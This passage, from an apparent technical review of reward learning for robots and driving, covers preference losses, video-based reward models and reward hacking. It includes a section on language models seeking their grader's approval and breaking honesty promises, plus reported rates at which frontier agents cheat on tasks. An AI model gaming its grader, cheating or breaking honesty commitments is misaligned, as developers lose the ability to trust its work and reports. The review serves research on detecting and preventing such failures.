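People also make mistakes, and the cross-entropy loss is sensitive to them. If the reward model's sum for the rejected clip is 5 higher than its sum for the chosen clip, the loss is about 5, and it rises by about 1 for each further point of difference. One wrong label can therefore influence training as much as several correct ones. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of any answer from falling below 5% and the loss from exceeding 3.

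Muslimani and colleagues propose a different loss, Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient that a program can optimise directly:

loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(G(A) − G(B)))

Here G is the return of a trajectory, y is 1 if the person preferred A and −1 if the person preferred B, and α determines how sensitive the loss is to small differences. Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. With α = 1, a difference of 5 in the wrong direction gives a loss of almost 2, the maximum, and a larger difference barely changes the loss. The program therefore stops adjusting to fit that label.

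They prove that, as α becomes very large, mistaken labels do not change which reward function is best if each pair has less than a 50% chance of being mislabeled. But the loss also ignores correct labels that the reward model strongly contradicts. If most clips show ordinary driving and only a few show a rare kind of crash, training could ignore the labels on the crash clips, which matter most.

In *Lunar Lander*, Muslimani and colleagues used the 148 comparisons from their user study to learn the eight weights. Agents trained with Soft-TAC landed on the pad in 70% of attempts on average, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant with ten runs of each. Agents trained on the game's own reward landed every time.

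They also tested Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, and Hopper, a simulated robot that has to hop forwards. Six or seven people had rated clips of each robot, and the researchers converted the ratings into thousands of comparisons per person.

| Robot | Comparisons per person | Return with Soft-TAC | Return with cross-entropy | Return with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
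| Reacher | 9,900 | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper | 5,700 | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

Neither difference between the two losses was statistically significant, and agents trained with either loss performed far worse than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues came much closer to true-reward performance with 700 comparisons on similar tasks. This may be partly because they kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved, whereas this experiment used an existing set of ratings.

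The clearest benefit was in *Gran Turismo 7*, a realistic racing game. To teach fast driving, the researchers compared 56 recorded drives by lap time, which gave 1,429 comparisons, and used these to learn the reward's weight on progress along the track. Soft-TAC set the weight to 7.0 and cross-entropy set it to 0.5, compared with 1.0 in the default reward. Averaged over 552 cars, the agents' best laps took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default reward. Cross-entropy did worst because the comparisons it could not fit cancelled the effect of those it could.

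The researchers also learned the weights for overtaking and collisions from 118 comparisons of driving style. For a timid style, Soft-TAC produced a collision penalty of 2.4 (the default was 0.5) and no reward for overtaking. Agents trained with these weights had fewer collisions and finished further back. For an aggressive style, it produced a collision penalty near zero and a large reward for overtaking. Those agents collided more often than agents with the default reward but did not finish significantly higher.

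These results show that a few comparisons can adjust a driving style when most of the reward function is already specified. They are weaker evidence that comparisons can be used to learn a whole driving reward. In the speed experiment, lap time determined every label, and a designer who has such a measure doesn't need people's judgments.

### Comparisons on several scales

Choosing between two drives can be hard if one is faster and the other safer. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two whole trajectories on each quality separately. A single reward model takes a quality's name as input and learns from all the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy learns to imitate recorded trajectories given their scores on each quality, and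 is then given high scores as input.

Torne and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks and on four tasks with a real robot arm, including folding shorts and setting a table. It improved on methods that used only success labels or a single overall preference by 38 percentage points. In one simulated task, the aim was to put a nut on the right peg quickly, but the recordings only showed the robot putting it on the left peg quickly or on the right peg slowly. The researchers report that policies trained this way can combine qualities that never occurred together in the data. The method postpones the choice of how to weight these qualities, but someone still has to decide how much carefulness to ask for when it conflicts with speed.

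In driving, some work described as learning from human feedback is closer to learning from demonstrations. For *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) collected recordings of a chosen driving style, such as aggressive driving. Their planner proposes several trajectories, and each earns more reward the closer it stays to the human driver's, with a separate term for the final position. They don't learn a reward model. The system scored 93.95 on NavSim, a driving benchmark, but the researchers credit the planning network's design for that score, so it doesn't measure how much the human feedback helped.

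### Choosing between demonstrations and comparisons

Demonstrations suit tasks that people do well and that are easy to record, such as ordinary driving. They are less useful for walking robots because, as *DAPPER* (2025) notes, the demonstrator must be skilled with the robot's controls and understand how it moves. *DAPPER* has people compare gaits instead. It trains several policies that move in different ways and picks clips from them that people can easily tell apart, since people struggle to judge between two nearly identical gaits.

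Comparisons need an agent that already does something worth comparing. If neither of two clips shows an arm near the cup, choosing between them teaches the program very little. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) therefore combines comparisons with demonstrations. The agent first imitates the demonstrations, then improves using a reward model trained on both. This helped it learn games that require a lot of exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

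The same order makes sense for driving. A car can learn to follow the road from recorded traffic, and comparisons can then correct the recorded drivers' habits that passengers dislike. Neither source can easily supply the penalty for a rare crash, so the designer would do better to derive it from an acceptable collision rate.

### Checking a learned reward

Knox and colleagues object that they see no way to evaluate a learned reward function without already knowing the true one. Christiano and colleagues could check their agents against the games' real scores, but driving has no such score. Knox and colleagues consider it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly when safety depends on it.

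The designer can partly test a reward model by setting aside some of the comparisons and checking whether the model predicts them, although a model can pass this test and still fail on situations that nobody has labelled. Knox and colleagues suggest applying their eight checks to learned rewards too. For a car, the designer can run the reward model on simulated trips that end in arrival, a crash or no departure, and calculate how often the car could crash and still score higher on average than if it never departed.

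The undetermined constant can undermine this calculation. Suppose a trip that ends in a crash lasts 300 steps and an episode with a parked car lasts 600. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises the return of crashing by 30 and of parking by 60, which may reverse their order. Comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish the two reward functions, so a designer who learned the reward this way must determine the constant before doing this calculation, for example by having people compare whole trips of different lengths.

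## Reward models that judge video

A reward model like those Christiano and colleagues trained covers one task, so a designer has to collect new labels to teach a robot another task. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on large collections of images and text, could avoid this. It takes an instruction such as "pull the drawer out" and a video of the attempt, and its output becomes the reward. In principle, one model can score any task that somebody can film and describe in words.

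### From a video to a number

The simplest method measures how well an image matches a sentence. CLIP, a widely used model, turns the image and the sentence into two equally long lists of numbers, or vectors. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the sentence fits the image. But CLIP scores one frame at a time, so a gripper holding a cup above a table gets the same score whether it has just lifted the cup or is about to put it down. Zhang, Wu and colleagues add in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) that such scores are not calibrated, so designers often have to rescale them or apply a threshold.

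Larger models can look at several frames and score a clip on a rubric, choose the better of two clips, or estimate how much of the task is complete at each step. *Large Reward Models* (2026) trains separate versions of one model for comparison (+1, −1 or 0), progress (0 to 1), and completion (0 or 1). Zhang and colleagues note that models usually compare two attempts more reliably than they score one, but errors build up if a program infers progress from a long chain of comparisons.

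The methods also differ in how often the model has to run. The table assumes a training run of 6,000 steps with 70 steps per episode.

| Method | When the program runs the model | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Image–text similarity | every step | 6,000, but each is fast |
| Score on a rubric | end of each episode | about 86 |
| Comparison of two clips | once per pair | as many as the designer wants labels |
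| Progress estimate | every step | 6,000 |

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large vision-language model takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer. At one second per answer, the rubric adds about a minute and a half to this run and the progress estimates add 100 minutes. Comparisons can also add little time, because the program can use them to fit a small Bradley–Terry reward model and then take every reward from that model. The rubric's disadvantage is that the agent gets only one number per episode.

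### RoboReward

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, first tested which kind of score a model should learn. For three simulated tasks, they trained a vision-language model to predict success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five levels. They then used each model's predictions to improve a robot policy. Both kinds of progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal, while the learned success labels did significantly worse. The simulator's signal was also a success label, so the difficulty lay in predicting that label from video. The difference may be because a failure mislabeled as a success receives the full reward, whereas a wrong progress score may be off by only one level.

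The researchers also trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy, and the more accurate models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They therefore built a benchmark to measure reward model accuracy on recordings of real robots. It uses five levels because people can label these more consistently than a continuous scale.

| Score | Final state in the video |
|---|---|
| 1 | no change relevant to the task |
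| 2 | a small but insufficient change |
| 3 | good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements not met |
| 4 | correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | every requirement met |

Training such a model requires examples of failure, but robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model that saw only successes could learn to answer 5 every time. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures in two ways. First, they kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. This is hindsight relabelling in reverse. Second, they kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot stops before finishing.

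A vision-language model described each video, a language model proposed new instructions, and a final check discarded examples whose score did not fit the rubric. Lee and colleagues also included RoboArena, a collection of real attempts, many of them failures, that people had scored. The training set had 45,072 pairs of videos and scores. The benchmark had another 2,831, with instructions that did not appear in training. A person checked every benchmark pair.

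They tested 22 models, including two of their own with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows how many levels off some of the models were on average.

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the base for RoboReward 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
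| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may rank differently. Errors also differ widely between robots, which the averages don't show. RoboReward 8B was off by 1.394 levels on videos of one two-armed robot, and Gemini 3 Pro's error ranged from about 0.4 to 1.5 depending on the dataset.

Most of the benchmark's failures were made by the same relabelling and cutting as those in the training data, which probably favours RoboReward. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, training reduced the base model's error only from 0.847 to 0.768. The smaller model's results also suggest this advantage. Training it without the artificial failures raised its error on the whole benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450 but barely changed its error on RoboArena, from 0.806 to 0.797. Lee and colleagues reply that RoboArena covers only one kind of robot and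 that the artificial failures are needed for the others. That is plausible, but the benchmark has few real failures on other robots with which to test it.

### The robot trials

Lee and colleagues then used the 8B model to train a real robot arm on two tasks it had not seen. The arm started with a policy that imitated recorded demonstrations and practised for 6,000 steps with each source of reward. A person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while the two models gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

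| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, was less accurate than RoboReward on the benchmark, and its rewards produced worse policies. This agrees with the simulations, although it compares only two models. The gap between RoboReward and the person, which was 16 successes against 18 on the drawer task, is uncertain with so few trials.

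### Progress at every step

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to estimate progress at every frame of a video. For a successful demonstration, the training label is the share of the video that has passed, so frame 30 of 60 gets 0.5. This rule doesn't work for a failed attempt, which may advance and then slip back. Robometer therefore also trains the model to pick the better of two videos, which lets it learn from failures without progress labels. It also pairs videos with the wrong instruction, and plays successful videos forwards and then backwards, with labels that fall as the robot appears to undo its work.

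The training data contained over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Liang and colleagues scored the model from −1 to 1 on how well it ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new scenes. It scored 0.31 when trained on progress labels alone, 0.54 when comparisons were added, and 0.64 when failed attempts were also added.

Training with Robometer's rewards raised a real robot arm's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward 4B. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

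Using elapsed time as a label assumes that progress is steady. Zhang and colleagues object that a robot may spend a long time aligning a plug and then finish in an instant. *Event2Reward* (2026) still uses time in successful demonstrations to set the scale, but also labels both successful and failed attempts based on how events within a video relate to one another.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a short explanation at each step of what has changed and what remains to be done, followed by a progress score from −100 to 100. Writing the explanation takes time, so the program can run the model less often than the robot acts and interpolate the rewards between scores.

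They tested it on 40 tasks, with robots that started from random movements and received no other reward. The robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 supplied the rewards. Robometer's rewards produced almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks. Robometer's earlier results came from an arm that already succeeded one time in five, so a reward model that can improve a working policy may not be able to train one that starts from random movements.

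Schroeder and colleagues use the progress score itself as the reward. They also tried potential-based shaping but found the plain score sufficient. Unlike shaping, the plain score can reward a robot for not finishing its task. If success ends the episode, an arm that stops at 90% progress can keep collecting reward, while an arm that finishes cannot. Subtracting a large enough penalty at every step removes the incentive to stop short, and Robometer's published training method includes such a penalty.

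### Whether policies learn to fool the model

A policy in training tries many movements that no dataset contains, and it repeats those that score well, even when the score is wrong. In an example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot had to assemble a nut. The vision-language model that supplied the rewards often reported success too early. The rewards rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

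Schroeder and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing the highest progress each model reported with the highest true reward. With GPT-5 and Gemini, failed training runs mostly had high reported progress and low true success. SOLE-R1's failures more often had low reported progress, which means that it correctly gave failed attempts low scores, but its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from. When the researchers trained SOLE-R1 on successful demonstrations and simple reversals of them, without realistic failures, policies got high reported progress without succeeding much more often.

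*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that video reward models can give the same trajectory contradictory rewards when somebody paraphrases the instruction. *D&A* (2026) tries to prevent models from reporting progress that didn't happen, without any training. It has the model describe the video and define success in words before scoring the video. This method matches or beats models trained specifically to give rewards.

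The most careful test so far is *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy opened the right drawer in 17% of runs and failed by opening the upper one in 14%. Training on Robometer's rewards raised success by 10 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 11. Training on the simulator's true signal raised success by 14 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. RoboReward 8B had the same problem as Robometer. The problem also appeared when a real arm ran the policies from simulation, with wrong-drawer failures rising from 8% to 24% after training with Robometer.

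A designer who watched only the success rate would have been satisfied, and Robometer's accuracy also looked good. If one picks a success and a failure at random, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure was a wrong-drawer run, this fell to 54%, hardly better than guessing. Such runs made up only about 17% of failures, so they barely affected the average:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

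This is consistent with the correlation that Lee and colleagues found, because they measured how often policies succeeded, and success did rise here. Their measure would not detect a second behaviour that increases along with success.

Luo and colleagues explain the result by comparing average scores. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32 because most failed runs accomplished little. Training makes a behaviour more common if it scores above the behaviours it can replace, so both successes and wrong-drawer runs became more common. A designer can check for this before training by running the starting policy a few hundred times, having someone label the wrong-object failures, and comparing the averages. The check was right in all nine of their studies. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted that training would make the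 robot stack the wrong cube more often, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%.

They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each run, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, re-renders the images and scores those, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. With this change, wrong-drawer failures no longer increased. Robometer's training had included mismatched instructions, but many of these probably came from quite different scenes, which a model can reject without distinguishing between drawers. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples that apply the same action to another object in the same scene.

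### A driving reward from video

Driving is harder to score in this way because an instruction like "drive safely" doesn't describe a particular final state. *DriveVLM-RL* uses two sentences for every frame, one describing a clear road with no accidents and the other describing a collision between two cars. CLIP compares each sentence with a top-down picture of the traffic, and the reward is half the first similarity minus half the second.

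These fixed sentences cannot describe a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb. A larger model, Qwen3-VL, therefore looks at several recent camera frames and writes a description of the danger, such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP measures how closely the current camera image matches this description, and the program lowers the reward accordingly.

Huang and colleagues deal with the slow model in three ways:

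- A fast object detector examines each frame, and the program calls Qwen3-VL only if it finds a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or one of eight kinds of animal. This happened in 11% of frames on quiet roads and 66% in dense traffic.
- The car doesn't wait for its rewards. It stores each step with the reward left blank, a separate process fills in the blanks at about one per second, and the learning algorithm trains mainly on completed steps.
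- After training, they discard all the vision-language models, and the car runs only the policy.

The detector saves time but can miss a danger outside its list, such as a mattress on the road. The policy also needs the top-down picture, which the simulator draws using perfect information. A real car would have to build it from its sensors.

The combined score sets a desired speed. The program limits the score to between −0.1 and 0.2 and rescales it to between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.05 becomes 0.5 and the desired speed is half the maximum. The reward is a measure of how closely the car matches this speed, multiplied by factors for lane position, heading and steadiness. As with Roach's desired speed, a stationary car can earn the full reward if the model wrongly detects danger.

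In CARLA, cars trained this way collided in 19% of episodes at the end of training and completed 4.0 routes per episode. Cars trained with the group's earlier method, which used only CLIP and fixed sentences, collided in 41% of episodes and completed 2.8 routes per episode. But collisions per kilometre were about the same, at 1.6 and 1.5. CLIP rewards designed for robot arms transferred badly, and a car trained with one of them averaged 1.5 km/h.

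*DriveReward* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score a planned trajectory based on the front camera image. The model has 1 billion parameters, far fewer than most used for robots. It writes out its reasoning before giving the score, and its training includes an extra geometry task to help it recognise when a trajectory would leave the road.

Huang and colleagues also removed the explicit penalty for collisions, and their cars still had low collision rates. They conclude that the car can learn to avoid collisions from the models' judgments of risk alone. But a collision still ended the episode, and that early ending was also the main deterrent in CARLA's original reward.

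## How training exploits errors in the reward

The cars that waited at green lights, the bicycle that rode in circles and the robot arm that opened the wrong drawer all earned reward for something nobody wanted. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is behaviour like this that earns high reward but fails to do what the designer wanted. Knox and colleagues consider both names unfair to the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward function.

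### Telling reward hacking from other failures

A policy can also behave badly when the reward function is correct. The training algorithm may not have found a good policy yet, or the policy may have learned a different goal that earned just as much reward during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, which works as long as the coin is at the right-hand end of the level.

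Comparing a bad trajectory with a minimally corrected one is the usual test for a loophole, and it can show whether the reward is at fault. Suppose a car saves 3 seconds by cutting a corner over the pavement. The reward function subtracts 1 for each second and 2 for touching the pavement. A 57-second trip that cuts the corner has a return of −59, and the corrected 60-second trip has a return of −60. The bad trip has the higher return, so this is reward hacking, and better training would make it more common.

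If the pavement penalty is 5, the bad trip has a return of −62 and the reward function ranks the trips correctly. The designer should then look at how the policy behaved during training. If it was already cutting corners, the algorithm hasn't found the better policy. If it kept off the pavement throughout training and cuts corners only in a town where the pavements are a different colour, it has probably learned to avoid the colour of the old town's pavements. More training in the old town wouldn't fix this, because the policy already earns the full reward there, but training in other towns might.

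### Three documented cases

In 2016, Clark and Amodei described an agent that OpenAI had trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) recounts that the boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. These items earn points and reappear after a while. Suppose a lap takes a minute and passes 20 items worth 10 points each, while three items in one spot reappear every 5 seconds. Circling that spot earns 360 points a minute, compared with 200 for racing. The fault is in the reward because following the course, which is the intended behavior, has the lower return.

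OpenAI trained a simulated hand to grasp an object, using a reward model learned from human judgments. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Real and apparent grasping look alike on video, so the reward model had little basis for scoring them differently, and holding a hand in front of a camera is much easier to learn than closing fingers around something. Comparing the returns of the two behaviours may give a tie if the designer computes both with the same reward model, but a second camera would show the difference.

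Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies to control cars joining a simulated highway. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward measured average speed. Some policies stopped the joining cars on the slip road and left them there. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth wants to join. If it joins, all ten slow to 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine travel at 30 and the average is 27, so stopping earns the higher reward. The average stays at 27 however long the stopped car waits, but that car's journey time keeps growing.

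### When a substitute reward is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can optimise a substitute, or proxy, without any risk of making things worse. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable.

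In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable if each policy is a fixed list of rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave out details if the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that remains.

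This second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else, while policy B cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The proxy gives A 0.6 and B 0.5, but the true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every finite environment. If the policy may randomise freely, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

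J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × N(s, a)

N(s, a) is the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. A small change in the policy shifts these counts slightly. Unless the two reward functions rank every possible shift the same way, some shift raises one sum and lowers the other. This is true even among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because small shifts are still possible among them.

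For a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but it can't simplify the true reward much. In a world with two states, two actions and therefore four deterministic policies, a simplified proxy could give one pair of policies equal value but had to rank the rest exactly as the true reward did.

A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues admit their definition may be too strict, since it counts good behaviours that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn little proxy reward and a lot of true reward, but nobody worries that training will miss this policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a usable one needs a threshold for the true reward.

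The alternative definition of reward hacking starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the proxy hackable if the policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose a car scores 60 on the true reward under the reference policy and 90 under the best possible policy. If optimising the proxy produces a policy that scores 65, that is disappointing but isn't hacking, whereas a score of 40 would be. This definition seems closer to what designers mean by the term.

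### More capable agents and sudden changes

The 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues were the earliest peer-reviewed work devoted to reward hacking that Skalse and colleagues knew of. For each of four simulated tasks, Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward and one or more faulty proxies. Some proxies gave an outcome the wrong weight, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured traffic only near a road junction. They then trained neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

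| Task | Error in the proxy | Lower true reward? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalty for acceleration too small | no | no |
| Traffic | penalty for lane changes too small | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed instead of journey time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the junction | yes | yes |
| COVID restrictions | health cost too small | no | no |
| COVID restrictions | political cost missing | yes | yes |
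| *Riverraid*, a video game | weight on smooth movement too small | no | no |
| *Riverraid* | penalty for shooting added | no | no |
| Insulin doses | health risk instead of treatment cost | yes | no |

On the highway, small networks let cars merge and slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the merging cars. The proxy reward jumped and the true reward fell sharply, so a designer who had extrapolated from the smaller networks would have had little warning. Controlling the cars more precisely also lowered the true reward, without changing the proxy reward much.

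The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some where hacking occurred. A designer therefore can't conclude that a proxy is safe to optimise just because it usually agrees with the true reward on ordinary trajectories.

Some of these results count as failures only under a particular choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because they take the view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but many patients would disagree. The highway example is more convincing because hardly anyone wants a car to wait on a slip road indefinitely.

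### How true quality rises and then falls

Measuring the harm from a learned reward takes many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of a language model's answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised the language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

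They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. This is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the trained policy is to produce that output than the starting policy was. Let d be the square root of this divergence. One method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its true score followed the curve

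R = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning the curve was

R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising.

For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, it is about 0.8 for the best of 6 answers, 1.25 for the best of 1,400 and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

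Random error in the proxy explains only part of the curve. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and for positive noise, so each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward. Under this assumption, true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. The fall must have another cause, such as kinds of answer that the proxy systematically overrates and that are rare until training favors them.

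Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. This differs from Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks did more harm, though a comparison of only two policy sizes would probably miss a sudden change at some other size.

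*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the number of comparisons, M. In a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gain over the starting policy is at most

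σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, then 3,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 4.1, and 300,000 support about 8.7. A hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 45%.

Their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this slow growth well. The results can't always distinguish √log M from log M, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted them far worse. The formula would be hard to apply to a robot because a designer has no obvious way to measure p.

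### Language models in 2026

Language models can also learn to pursue their grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each on invented documents about what the grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty in 87% of runs when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke the promise in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively. Whenever the grader is right, a model earns the same return by serving the grader as by serving the developer, so comparing returns on such tasks can't show which goal it has.

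Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. InternetUA's news report on the same tests, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

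### Defences during training

**Staying close to a trusted policy.** The designer can subtract a penalty for departing from a policy that already behaves acceptably, and maximise

J(π) − λ × KL(π, π_trusted)

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of this kind had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. It kept the policy from going far past the point where the true score peaked, but it did not raise that peak. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

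KL divergence is also a poor measure of danger. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps of a tenth of a second, so a harmless change in steering that adds 0.001 to the divergence at each step adds 6 in total. Raising the probability of running a particular red light from 1% to 100% adds only log 100, or about 4.6, so it is penalized less than the steering change.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect reward hacking by measuring how much a policy's choices differed from those of a trusted policy. The best detector for each task rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one 71% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

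The program can train several reward models and use the lowest prediction, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. If three models give a strange movement 5, 5 and −3, it earns −3 under the first method. Aouad and colleagues list such ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. The title of one study they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. It would probably not have stopped the simulated hand, because models trained on judgments from the same camera would all overrate the same false grasp.

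**Limiting the total reward.** If the boat could earn points for each item only once, circling would soon earn nothing. CaRL limits its main reward in a similar way, so progress along the route can earn at most 100 per trip. The argument for a limit rests on arithmetic, and the CaRL experiments don't test the limit separately because CaRL's reward also differed from Roach's in several other ways. A limit prevents a policy from collecting the same reward endlessly, but it doesn't prevent a false success, so the hand could still collect the full reward for a grasp without grasping anything.

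**Fresh human labels.** People can keep supplying labels as the policy changes, as they did for Christiano and colleagues. The evidence for this is stronger. Without new labels, the *Pong* agent sometimes learned to play endless rallies. Pan and colleagues also cite the 2018 Atari work on preferences and demonstrations, in which agents trained against a frozen reward model eventually had high predicted scores and low actual ones. Gao and colleagues found that training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the true score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. However, people can only correct errors they can see, so those judging the simulated hand would have needed a better view as well as the chance to give new labels.

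The designer can track a separate measure of success that the policy isn't training on, and stop training when that measure falls while the reward is still rising. Recording journey times, for example, would catch the highway policy. The measure can fall suddenly, so the designer has to check it often and keep earlier versions of the policy.

The measure must also cover the failure the designer wants to detect. Luo and colleagues' robot arm opened the wrong drawer more often even as its success rate rose. In driving, crashes are the hardest failures to track because they are rare. If a policy's crash rate doubles from one to two per 500,000 km, a test of 500,000 km could easily miss the change, and even a test of 5 million km would show only about 20 crashes instead of 10.

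## Revising a reward by trial and error

A designer who sees a trained policy do something unwanted usually edits the reward function and trains again. Knox describes the usual process as a loop:

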